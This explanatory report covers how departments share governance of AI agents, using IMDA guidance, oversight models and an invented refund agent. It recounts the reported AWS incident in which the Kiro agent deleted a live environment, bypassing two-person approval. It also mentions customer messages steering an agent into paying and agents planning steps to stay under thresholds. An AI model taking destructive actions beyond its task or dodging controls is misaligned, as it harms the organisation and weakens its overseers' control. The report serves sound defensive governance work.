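# How product, engineering, operations and compliance share the governance of AI agents

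## AI agents and the departments that share responsibility for them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan actions and carry them out with tools, over several steps, towards a goal that someone has set. Companies now run agents that answer customers, write code, sort IT helpdesk requests and draft internal reports. Several departments usually share responsibility for this work. Typically, product asks for the agent, engineering builds it, operations deals with its results, and compliance has to show that those results were lawful. Governing agents means settling how these departments decide what an agent may do, monitor what it does and answer for the outcome.

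The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that build or buy agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the notice of the first version from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as a living document of recommendations. IMDA has since revised it with feedback from more than 60 companies and added company case studies. Version 1.5 is dated 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June.

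### The parts of an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition of an AI agent, but its list of parts provides a workable description. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, that takes in and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and what it must not do. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or from the organisation's documents. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that its output can create a database entry, send an email or make a payment.

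IMDA adds two parts, controls and logs, to keep the other parts within bounds. The controls consist of access controls, guardrails and requirements that a person approve certain steps. Access controls set what the agent can see, use or change, and guardrails are software that checks its behaviour before, during or after an action. Logs record what the agent did, so that someone can later trace a fault or establish who was responsible.

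A chatbot could have most of these parts, but an agent uses them in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and then starts again. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It uses "plans" to describe a pattern of output, without implying human-like thought.

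In fixed automation, a programmer writes out every branch, and a reviewer can read them all before launch. A refund program, for example, might pay if the order is less than thirty days old and the item has been returned. An agent handling refunds might check the order, then the courier's record, then ask the customer for a photograph, then consult the returns policy, choosing each step based on the results so far. If it has five tools and makes six calls in a case, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences, even before counting differences in what customers write. No department can approve all of these beforehand, but people can approve what shapes them: the goal, the instructions, the permitted actions (everything the agent's tools and access rights allow it to do) and the points at which a person must step in.

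The difference is one of degree. According to IMDA, most company deployments are hybrids that combine fixed rules with a limited amount of choice. A firm can also require an agent to follow a written procedure, and some work is better suited to an ordinary fixed workflow. The more tightly a firm constrains the sequence of steps, the more of the old kind of review still applies. But tighter constraints also remove some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful for solving problems, as Reid and colleagues observe of the customer-facing agents they learned about from Australian industry.

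### Four functions, and security

A function is a part of an organisation with its own responsibility, and an agent usually touches at least four of them.

Product decides what the agent is for. It knows which customers or employees have the problem the agent is meant to solve, and it is responsible for the decision to use an agent. Engineering builds the agent or configures one that the company has bought. It knows things that outsiders cannot easily see, such as which model is running, which tools it can call and how it tends to fail. It is responsible for testing the agent before launch and maintaining the software afterwards. Operations runs the work that the agent affects. In a shop, operations means the customer service desk and the people who reconcile the day's payments. They know the exceptions missing from the written procedure, and they are responsible for the daily result, whether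 a person or the agent produced it. Compliance knows the law, the regulator's expectations and the company's own policies, and is responsible for making sure the company can show that it followed them.

Real organisations divide the work in other ways. IMDA's illustration puts product managers, designers and engineers in a single product team, lists cybersecurity separately, and does not name operations or compliance. A PwC Singapore case study that IMDA includes comes closer to the fourfold division. PwC's system uses three agents to draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the business need is legitimate and stays accountable for responsible use. A technology risk team advises on regulation, security and access rights. An in-house unit, the AI Factory, designs, builds and monitors the application, and specialists check and approve each draft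 before they use it. These roles correspond fairly well to product, compliance, engineering and operations. However, the account is the company's own, and it covers a use that tolerates mistakes, since every output is a first draft that a professional will rework. PwC gives no measure of whether the division prevented any mistakes.

Security teams are harder to categorize because they supply some controls and test other people's. IMDA gives them responsibility for the baseline guardrails and design templates that engineers adapt, and also asks them to attack the system to find its weaknesses.

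Departments know different things, which can cause problems even when everyone is competent. A compliance officer who reads "never refund more than $500" in an agent's instructions may think this guarantees the limit. An engineer will know that the language model may not always follow the instruction, and that a block in the payment tool is much more reliable. But the engineer may not know whether $500 is the right limit.

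None of this makes the software responsible. Reid and colleagues point out that an employer cannot usefully threaten an agent with dismissal or a lawsuit. They argue that each agent needs an identifiable party who is responsible for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

### Older ways of sharing control

Organisations had ways of dividing control over risky work long before agents arrived, and three of them still shape how departments approach the subject.

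Separation of duties is the simplest way to divide responsibility. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in the glossary entry *Separation of Duty (SOD)* as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. A company can enforce this statically, by defining roles that the same user may never hold together, or dynamically, at the moment of access. Under the two-person rule, which is dynamic, any authorised user may begin an operation, but a different authorised user must complete it.

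The two-person rule assumes that two users make separate judgements. A single agent with tools to both approve and pay a refund breaks the rule, but a firm can fix this by splitting the tools between agents. A subtler problem arises when the second user is another agent. Reid and colleagues count separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend to agents, but they warn that a flaw in a specification recurs in every agent that runs from it. Two copies of the same agent would formally satisfy the rule, but a misleading invoice that fooled the first would quite likely fool the second.

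Change approval boards address a different risk, that someone alters a working system and breaks it. NIST's *configuration control board* entry describes a group of qualified people who regulate and approve changes to hardware, software and documentation throughout a system's life. Such boards serve compliance as well as engineering. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, explains that compliance and security managers rely on the process for evidence that someone authorised each change, and that a common regulatory requirement is for somebody other than the author to approve it. (DORA's own findings, from 2019, count against outside boards as a way of catching errors.)

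A change-approval board assumes that a system's behaviour stays the same between approved changes. But an agent's behaviour can shift without any change to its configuration, because customers send a new kind of message or its memory fills with different material. Approving an agent therefore means approving a range of behaviour, some of which nobody has yet seen. Language models are also sensitive to minor differences in wording, so a one-line revision of the instructions, which a board might treat as documentation and approve with little scrutiny, can alter what the agent does. The board still has a role in reviewing changes. PwC Singapore's AI Factory monitors the underlying models for changes and puts updates through the firm's standard change process, and IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a review.

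The "three lines" model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) groups people by their relation to a risk. The current version, published on 8 July 2026, is in The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) and replaced an earlier paper. The governance commentator Norman Marks quotes the new definitions in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*. Management, the first line, owns the risks and designs and operates the controls. Second-line roles provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance that the arrangements work.

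Under that scheme, product, engineering and operations belong to the first line and compliance to the second. The lines are roles, however, and a department may hold more than one. Under the IIA's 2020 text of the model, a team or even an individual may combine first- and second-line responsibilities, but the first line remains responsible for managing risk however much the second helps. Marks asks whether information security sits in both lines, since it operates controls and also advises others on theirs. He thinks the new definition is so broad that it is no longer clear who falls outside it, and he doubts that it would change any board decision. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is unclear where security belongs, and agents make the question more pressing.

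Oversight by a second line works if the second line can see what the first is doing in time to object. Agents act at machine speed, and Reid and colleagues expect them to overwhelm any oversight that depends on people passing problems upwards at a human pace. One response is to automate oversight too. Second-line compliance checks now often run automatically and continuously alongside the first line, according to *Unpicking the Three Lines*, from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountancy institute. This makes oversight faster but blurs the roles further. A compliance team that writes a rule to stop an agent's payment mid-run has begun to operate a control, which the 2026 wording assigns to management. The 2020 text permits that mixture for the first two lines but not for internal audit, which must decline to give assurance on anything it has recently been responsible for, so an auditor who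 helps to design an agent's guardrails cannot then audit them.

### A refund agent

In this invented case, an online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the payment, applies the returns policy, and either pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. It receives 1,000 requests a day: 900 for up to $50, 90 for more than $50 and up to $500, and 10 for more than $500.

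Each function would come to this agent with a different worry, and the answers would change different parts of it.

| Function | What its people would ask | Part of the agent that the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Which complaints should the agent settle alone, and would a fixed rule do for most of the 900 small ones? | Instructions |
| Engineering | Can the payment tool reject an amount over the limit whatever the model produces? If a payment call times out and the agent tries again, does the customer get the money twice? | Tools and access controls |
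| Operations | Who picks up the cases that the agent passes on, and how many can they take in a day? | Human approvals |
| Compliance | Do customers with the same claim get the same answer, and could the company show a regulator why it refused one of them? | Instructions and logs |
| Security | Could a customer write a message that steers the agent into paying? | Guardrails and access controls |

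If the retailer granted every request, the 900 small refunds could cost at most $45,000 a day (900 × $50), and so could the 90 in the middle band (90 × $500). The 10 large ones would cost more than $5,000, with no upper limit. A product manager would be right to consider any single $50 refund trivial, but if the engineer's retry fault paid every small refund twice, it could lose as much in a day as granting the whole middle band at its maximum. Operations might be the first to notice, when the day's payments failed to reconcile, but have no way to tell why.

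No single department owns the threshold below which the agent pays claims automatically. Product would want it high because customers dislike waiting. Operations would also want it high if the service desk is short of staff, but low if the desk has to handle complaints about the agent's mistakes. Security would point out that some customers will claim $49 once they learn that the agent automatically pays claims under $50.

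IMDA describes a sharper version of this conflict, in which a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent is doing what its own department asked. Two managers might settle this disagreement by phone, but the agents can keep repeating it in every case above the threshold until someone with authority over both departments sets a single refund limit.

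## What an agent is permitted to do

The retailer's agreed rule, "the agent may refund up to $50", doesn't specify whether the agent can open any customer's order or only the one in question, whether it can edit the order or only read it, or whether the limit applies to each payment or to each customer. A full statement of an agent's permitted actions covers which systems it can reach, whether it can write as well as read, what amounts it can move, for how long, and under whose identity. How much the agent may do without asking anyone is a separate property, called its autonomy.

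IMDA distinguishes between tools that run only in a sandbox (a closed environment that cannot affect anything else), tools that reach the organisation's own databases, and tools that reach outside services. In each system, an agent may be allowed only to read data or also to change it. The refund agent needs to read orders, courier records and the returns policy, but to write only case notes and refunds.

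Permitted actions are harder to list for a computer-use agent than for an agent with a short set of predefined tools. A computer-use agent works through a screen and browser and can do whatever a person could do at that computer, so its permitted actions depend on which accounts are logged in and which sites the machine can reach.

### Policy, instructions and access rights

The $50 limit can appear in three places. Company policy states what the retailer has decided to allow. The agent's instructions contain a figure that the model reads. The agent's payment account has access rights that determine what the payment system will accept.

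The refund limits in the policy, the agent's instructions and its payment account can easily stop matching. Suppose the policy limit is $50, but a product manager raised the figure in the instructions to $75 for a holiday sale and forgot to change it back, and an engineer set up the agent's payment account by copying a supervisor's, which accepts refunds of up to $500. The agent now routinely breaks the policy by paying $75 claims, and a confused or manipulated agent could pay $500. If each of the day's 1,000 requests ended in one payment of the maximum size, the account would allow $500,000 in refunds, compared with $50,000 under a $50 cap. An account limit that is too low costs less but still causes trouble, because an agent whose account accepts only $30 may promise a customer $45 and then fail to pay it.

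A payment limit is firmer when the payment system enforces it than when it is only written in the agent's instructions. The model produces its next step from those instructions, the customer's message and anything else the agent has retrieved. The instructions make a forbidden payment less likely, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that they don't stop the payment if the model proposes it anyway. A customer might even write a message that the model treats as a new instruction. The payment system compares the amount with the limit, and no wording in the conversation can change the result.

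IMDA recommends system-level rules over prompts, especially for riskier actions. If an agent should never call a particular tool, engineers can block calls to it. If the agent must check an order before paying, they can build that sequence into the workflow. IMDA adds that system-level rules can apply uniformly, whereas rules written in prompts tend to vary between users.

A system-level rule works only if someone can express it as a condition, which is easy for "no refund above $50" and hard for "do not send an offensive reply". For harmful content, which takes many forms, IMDA accepts that a safeguard based on another model may work best, and it recommends extra monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable. A system will also enforce a limit that has been set to the wrong amount. In the example above, compliance could show an auditor the policy, product the instructions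 and engineering the cap on the payment account, and all three would be correct that a limit exists, even if the amount was wrong.

### Identity and delegation

The payment system can apply the agent's limit only if it can distinguish the agent from other users. If the agent logs in through the service desk's shared account, it has all of the desk's permissions, and the logs will show its payments as made by staff.

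IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, so that somebody is accountable for the agent. It should also record the capacity in which the agent acts, since an agent may work independently on one task and on behalf of a named employee on the next. IMDA wants a central system to issue and track these identities, partly so that the organisation can remove the ones it no longer needs.

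Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should get only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA also proposes that, by default, an agent's authority should expire after a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to pass it on to another agent. An agent that needs more authority should have an explicit way to request it.

IMDA adds a ceiling as a rule of thumb. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a service desk employee who can approve refunds of up to $200 could not authorise an agent to refund $500. The ceiling and least privilege are different tests, and an agent should pass both. It should be able to take only actions that its task requires and that the delegating person may also take. An agent that inherits all of that person's permissions passes the ceiling test but may still have far more access than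 its task requires.

In the refund case, the customer starts the work but has no authority over the retailer's money. The agent therefore has to act under the authority of someone at the retailer, such as the head of customer service.

IMDA notes that existing identity systems typically assign fixed permissions in advance and assume that each login belongs to one individual. They work poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or when an agent creates other agents to do part of its work. IMDA presents its recommendations as interim practices while the industry develops better standards.

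In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, puts several of these limits into a single credential for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential stating which employee records the agent can access, which contribution rates and expense limits apply, and the maximum total it can transfer, set at base salaries plus a declared margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so the agent works with reference codes and has no sensitive figures to leak. If base salaries came to $400,000 and the margin were 5%, the hardware would block any total above $420,000. But the ceiling alone would not catch an error that overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount. The case study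 describes the company's own kind of technology and gives no error rates.

### The record for the refund agent

An agent record brings these decisions together. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent's purpose, risk classification, owner and tool configuration. An agent missing a purpose, owner or risk classification cannot start work. The design also stores a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition. If anyone edits the instructions or adds a tool, the hash no longer matches, and someone has to register the agent again.

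The retailer's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund agent | Function that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund requests for goods bought from the retailer's own shop | Product |
| Owner | Product manager for returns | Product |
| Identity | Its own account, which no person or other agent may use | Security |
| Delegated by | Head of customer service, who can personally approve up to $1,000 | Operations |
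| Version | Model, instructions and tool list, with a hash of all three | Engineering |
| Can read | The returns policy, and the order, payment and courier records for the case | Engineering |
| Can write | Case notes, and refunds to the original payment method | Engineering |
| Amount | Up to $50 per refund | Product proposes, compliance checks against policy |
| Duration | Customer data for one case at a time; the whole permission lapses after 90 days unless the owner renews it | Security |
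| Prohibited | Changing a customer's address or payment details | Compliance |
| Risk tier | The class the retailer gives to small, recoverable payments | Compliance |
| Checkpoints | Claims over $50 go to the service desk | Operations |
| Logs | Every tool call, every refusal and the reason given | Compliance states the need, engineering provides them |

Engineering should also note beside each limit whether software enforces it or it exists only in the agent's instructions, since this is the detail most likely to surprise the other functions.

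The team that supplies a field may not have the authority to approve it. In IMDA's example of how teams might divide the work, senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access.

If the retailer bought the agent from a vendor, engineering might not be able to fill in every row. IMDA suggests asking the vendor for narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the vendor cannot provide them, IMDA suggests restricting what the agent can reach. In another of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's system by default.

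### Three refunds of $40

Suppose a customer requests and receives three $40 refunds, one after another. Each payment is below the $50 limit in the record, so the payment system accepts them all, and the customer receives $120 without anyone at the service desk seeing the case. The customer may have had three faulty items, or may have split one $120 claim into three to avoid review. A check that looks at one payment at a time cannot detect the pattern in either case.

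Kaptein and colleagues designed their framework for this sort of problem. They start from the path, the sequence of steps that an agent has taken so far on a task, and they define a policy as a function (with their notation slightly simplified here):

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, including its record. P is the path so far, and s is the agent's proposed next step. Σ is the shared state, which holds relevant facts from outside this path, such as what other agents have done. The output is the probability that s would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same output) so that an auditor can later reproduce any decision.

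Ordinary access control is a special case that checks only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. The retailer's payment cap also checks the amount, but it does not take into account anything that happened earlier. A prompt does not fit the definition because it never evaluates a proposed step.

For the refund agent, the retailer could write a policy that returns 1 if the proposed refund would bring the total refunds paid to the customer in the past 30 days above $50, and 0 otherwise. The first $40 refund passes. The second would bring the total to $80, so the policy returns 1 and the system can hold the payment until a person has looked at it. If the customer makes all three claims in one conversation, the path contains the earlier payment. Three separate conversations produce three paths that only the shared state can connect,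 so the retailer would have to keep a running total for each customer there.

The timing of the checks also matters. If three conversations run at once and each check reads the total before any payment has been recorded, all three will read $0 and pass. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their reference implementation, which may miss violations when many agents run at once because its shared state takes time to update. For refunds, an engineer could close the gap by making the payment tool reserve the amount before it pays.

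The same approach covers sequences that involve no money. An agent may have good reason to read confidential records and to send external email, but sending email after reading the records could leak data. Access rights either permit both actions or forbid one of them entirely. A policy over the path can allow external email until the agent reads the records and forbid it afterward.

When several policies apply to a step, the framework combines their outputs into one score:

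v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The score is meant to be the probability that the step violates at least one policy. Depending on the score, the system lets the step go ahead, pauses it for a correction or human approval, or blocks it and ends the task. Many small concerns can add up to a large score. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, which could stop a step that no single policy would have stopped. The formula gives a true probability only if the violations are independent, and refund rules often overlap.

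A risk budget, B, limits risk across the whole organisation. The organisation tries to get as much value as it can from its agents' completed tasks while keeping the expected sum of the tasks' final scores at or below B. Value has to be included because a system that blocked every task would have no violations but would be useless. Kaptein and colleagues explain that B = 0.1 means tolerating an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment. If the refund agent were handling 20 cases at once, each with a final score of 0.01, the expected number would be 0.2, twice the budget. The retailer would then have to tighten the rules, run fewer cases or accept a larger budget. The framework does not determine which cases to stop, and in its basic form it counts a $40 mistake the same as a $4,000 one, although Kaptein and colleagues consider it trivial to add costs.

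The budget is the least usable part of the proposal for now. The reference implementation treats the scores as indications of severity, because nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to turn the scores into reliable probabilities. A budget of 0.1 therefore does not yet correspond to a known number of violations. The refund rule avoids this problem because it only adds up payments and compares the total with a threshold. Kaptein and colleagues expect that most of the policies organisations need will be this simple. They suggest that compliance staff could choose a template and fill in the numbers without programming, then use the rule only to flag cases before letting it block any. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, the company that built the reference implementation.

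Even a simple rule works only if the agent cannot bypass the check. An agent that can write and run code might call the payment system directly. The framework also assumes that agents do not plan their steps to stay under the thresholds, an assumption its own paper calls fragile.

The March 2026 paper by Kaptein and colleagues gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, has since postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

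### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

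Amazon disputed this account in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

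Both accounts could be true. A role with excessive permissions could have made the deletion possible, and Kiro could still have chosen it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, citing the Financial Times report, says that Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people. But Amazon's systems treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, so it could push the change without approval.

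If that is accurate, Kiro stayed within IMDA's ceiling, since it had no more authority than the person it worked for. But its permissions would have failed the least-privilege test unless its task required the power to delete a live environment. In the earlier notation, Kiro received H when it should have received T ∩ H.

A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but might have been less likely to do it. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, told Tech Brew for *A vibe check for AI coding* that human operators have some understanding of what they should not do, whereas an AI will use whatever resources it can access to reach its goal. This is one analyst's view, but it suggests a reason to review old permissions before giving them to an agent, which may use excess access that staff have ignored for years.

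The published accounts do not identify who set up the role, so working out which function could have noticed the mismatch involves some guesswork. The engineer knew that Kiro was running but, according to Amazon, was using a role with broader permissions than expected. A security team could have looked up everything the role allowed, but might not have known that an agent was about to use it. Operations would have known how deleting the environment would affect customers. Compliance could have cited a rule requiring two approvals without knowing that this role bypassed it.

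Engineering and security together were probably best placed to catch the problem before Kiro started, by comparing the role's permissions with those the task required. An agent record with the entry "acts as: the engineer's own role" would have given them a reason to look. They could also have tried forbidden actions in a test environment to see whether the system refused them, a check IMDA recommends before deployment.

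Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, meaning access to live systems, though The Stack notes that the company did not define a "peer" or specify whether the rule covers access by agents. (Amazon denies a separate claim, from March 2026, that junior engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, Fortune (2026) reports.)

Some technical controls can distinguish an agent from its user. AWS now marks requests that come through the servers it manages to connect AI agents to its services. A customer can write an access policy that blocks marked deletion requests but still lets an engineer make the same deletions by hand. An agent that runs commands directly under an engineer's login bypasses those servers, so its requests are unmarked and look like the engineer's.

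## Levels of autonomy and risk tiers

An access policy can stop an agent from deleting a live system, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should ask someone before taking the actions the policy allows. That depends on how much autonomy the agent is given. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Autonomy is also separate from the range of actions an agent is permitted to take, so an agent whose only tool is a calculator still has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

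Suppose the retailer builds two refund agents with the same model, tools and $50 limit on the payment account. One prepares each refund and waits for a clerk to approve it. The other pays immediately, and a supervisor reads the log the next morning. If a clerk needs two minutes per claim, approving the 900 small claims for the first agent takes 30 hours of clerks' time a day, while the second agent needs none. But if a fault makes the agent accept claims for goods that nobody returned, the clerks checking the first agent's refunds have 900 chances to notice. With the second agent, the retailer could lose up to $45,000 before the supervisor reads the log.

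### Five levels, named by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the user does. As an example, they imagine the same agent at each level handling a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a refund claim.

| Level and user's role | The research request | A refund claim |
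|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and completes code | A clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to summarise the order |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time | The agent checks the courier's record while the clerk examines the photograph |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks for advice; the user can comment or pause it, but may be unable to edit its work directly | The agent asks the clerk how to read an unclear clause in the returns policy |
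| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | The agent settles the claim and asks the clerk to approve the payment |
| 5. Observer | The agent writes the report alone; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch | The agent pays, and a supervisor reads the log |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a refund, that is the customer, who should not be approving the payment, so the table treats the service desk as the user. Their definition also allows the user to be another agent, so a "level 4" payment may have had no human approver. An organisation that adopts the levels has to specify whose involvement they measure.

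The level numbers can also mislead, so it is safer to use the names of the roles. IMDA describes a similar scale with four steps and no consultant role, so its fourth step is an agent that a person only observes. If compliance used that scale and engineering used the five levels, both could approve a "level 4" agent and mean different things.

### Adding what the agent can do

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps the five autonomy levels and adds a second axis, agency, for what an agent can see and affect. Agency largely corresponds to permitted actions. At agency level 1, the agent works only with the text it receives. Level 2 adds safe local tools, and level 3 lets the agent read outside sources. At level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as submitting a final document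 or making a payment.

Who approves an action doesn't change how easily it can be reversed. Requiring a clerk's approval may prevent a bad payment, but it doesn't make the money any easier to recover once it is sent.

An agent's autonomy and its reach are separate properties, but a sensible choice of one depends on the other. An agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries can have high autonomy because it cannot change any official record. An agent that updates such records can still be acceptable if a person triggers each step. An agent that completes a whole procurement process alone, writing to official records as it goes, is the hardest to justify. Safin and Balta explain that people have fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy rises, so the agent's reach should shrink to what the model can handle reliably.

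However, the second axis doesn't account for amounts. A $5 refund and a $5,000 refund are both payments, so the agent that settles small claims alone ends up in the same corner as the procurement agent. Safin and Balta present their scheme as a qualitative aid that still needs empirical testing. To decide how much autonomy a refund agent should have, the retailer also needs to measure how bad a mistake would be.

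### From a judgement to a rule

People from product, engineering and compliance might disagree about whether an agent should pay a particular $340 claim. A risk tier lets them settle the question once for a whole class of claims and fix how much autonomy the agent has in handling them. Engineering can then use the same rule to configure the workflow, operations to staff it, and compliance to check it.

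IMDA's most detailed example comes from Dayos, a Singapore automation company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers.

Tier 1, with 60% of tickets, covers low-severity, reversible requests such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket is closed. No engineer is involved, but every two weeks a reviewer audits a selection of the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores. Tier 2, with 30%, covers work such as diagnosing a failed connection between systems. The agent investigates and proposes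 a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. Tier 3, with the remaining 10%, covers security changes, permission changes and releases to live systems. The agent does not handle these, although Dayos will reconsider some as safeguards improve.

Deciding which tier an action belongs in still takes judgement. Access requests are in tier 1 and permission modifications in tier 3, yet granting someone access usually means changing a permission. The case study does not explain how Dayos separates them. A password reset is also less reversible than it looks. If an impostor requests one, the impostor would also be the person confirming the agent's proposal. IT can reset the password again but cannot undo what the impostor has read.

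Dayos sells the platform that the agent runs on. Its press release presents the case as evidence for the product and lists a starter subscription at $60,000 a year (Dayos, 2026). The published results are a 45-day changeover and $121,000 a year saved in licence costs, with no error rate for any tier. In a later announcement, published in Vietnam Investment Review as *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement*, the company claims that the agent resolves 60% of tier 1 tickets autonomously. The case study describes tier 1 as fully automated and as 60% of all tickets. If both percentages are correct, the agent resolves only 36% of all tickets on its own (0.6 × 0.6), but one may be a misstatement of the other.

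The pharmaceutical company MSD, in another IMDA case study, uses five "levels of agency" to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets. The levels are based on factors such as what the agent may do, which data it can use and how people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels take a lightweight governance route. Those at the middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to an enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that checks agents against policy while they run, and intends to have it in place before enabling those levels. This is also the company's own account, and it does not include how many agents took each route or whether any review stopped one.

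Stricter review for higher tiers gives a team a reason to describe its agent as simpler than it is. Even people with no such incentive can disagree about how autonomous an agent is. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which three researchers scored ten applications by reading their code. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for how the application kept a person involved, but only 0.30 for what actions it could take, partly because developers can add custom tools that are easy to miss. The pilot was small and its raters were researchers, but it is a good reason for engineering to list an agent's tools before other functions try to score it.

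### Tiering the refund agent

The retailer decides to apply Dayos's three questions to its refunds.

Claims up to $50 are low severity, and reviewing all 900 of them each day would take 30 hours. But IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, and recovering a mistaken $40 could easily cost more than $40. The agent record places the agent in a tier for "small, recoverable payments", but "losses the company is willing to absorb" would be more accurate. With that change, everyone accepts tier 1, and the agent pays these claims without human review.

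Claims over $500 have no upper limit, but there are only ten a day. If each takes 15 minutes, staff can handle them all in two and a half hours. They go into tier 3, where the agent passes them to staff without attempting a decision.

Product and compliance disagree about the 90 claims in between. Product wants them in tier 1 because no single mistake can cost more than $500 and customers dislike waiting. Compliance wants tier 2, with a clerk approving each payment, because one fault could affect all 90 claims and cost $45,000 in a day. Product can reply that compliance has already agreed to let the agent pay the small claims, which also add up to $45,000 a day.

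So severity per day can't separate the two bands. The stronger argument for compliance is that oversight is feasible here. At five minutes each, 90 reviews take seven and a half hours, about one clerk's working day. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how often the agent would be wrong, which nobody knows before launch. Tier 1 would also require engineering to raise the payment account's limit from $50 to $500, so the agent could then mistakenly pay $500 on a $40 claim.

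The retailer could set a rule in advance for settling such disputes. The third row below assumes that 60 of the 90 claims are for $200 or less.

| Tie-break rule | What happens to the 90 claims | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter tier wins | A clerk reviews all of them | 7.5 staff hours a day, slower refunds, and a way for any function to block autonomy by scoring high |
| Whoever bears the losses decides | Tier 1, if product bears them | Up to $45,000 a day at risk, and compliance may have to defend a decision it opposed |
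| Split the band at $200 | The agent pays 60 and a clerk reviews 30 | 2.5 staff hours a day, up to $12,000 a day at risk, and another threshold for customers to exploit |
| Start strict, then look again after 30 days | A clerk reviews 2,700 claims before anyone reconsiders the tier | 225 staff hours, and a result that depends on how carefully the clerk reviews |

Starting strict is probably the best choice for a new agent. Like the rule that the stricter tier wins, it produces the missing error rate for the whole band, but it also commits the retailer to reconsidering the tier once that rate is known. Product and compliance should agree on the threshold before the trial starts. They might move the band to tier 1 if the clerk corrects fewer than 2% of the agent's decisions, or 54 of the 2,700. Without an agreed figure, they would probably have the same argument again a month later. (Who has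 the authority to change a tier is a separate question.)

### Where tiers go wrong

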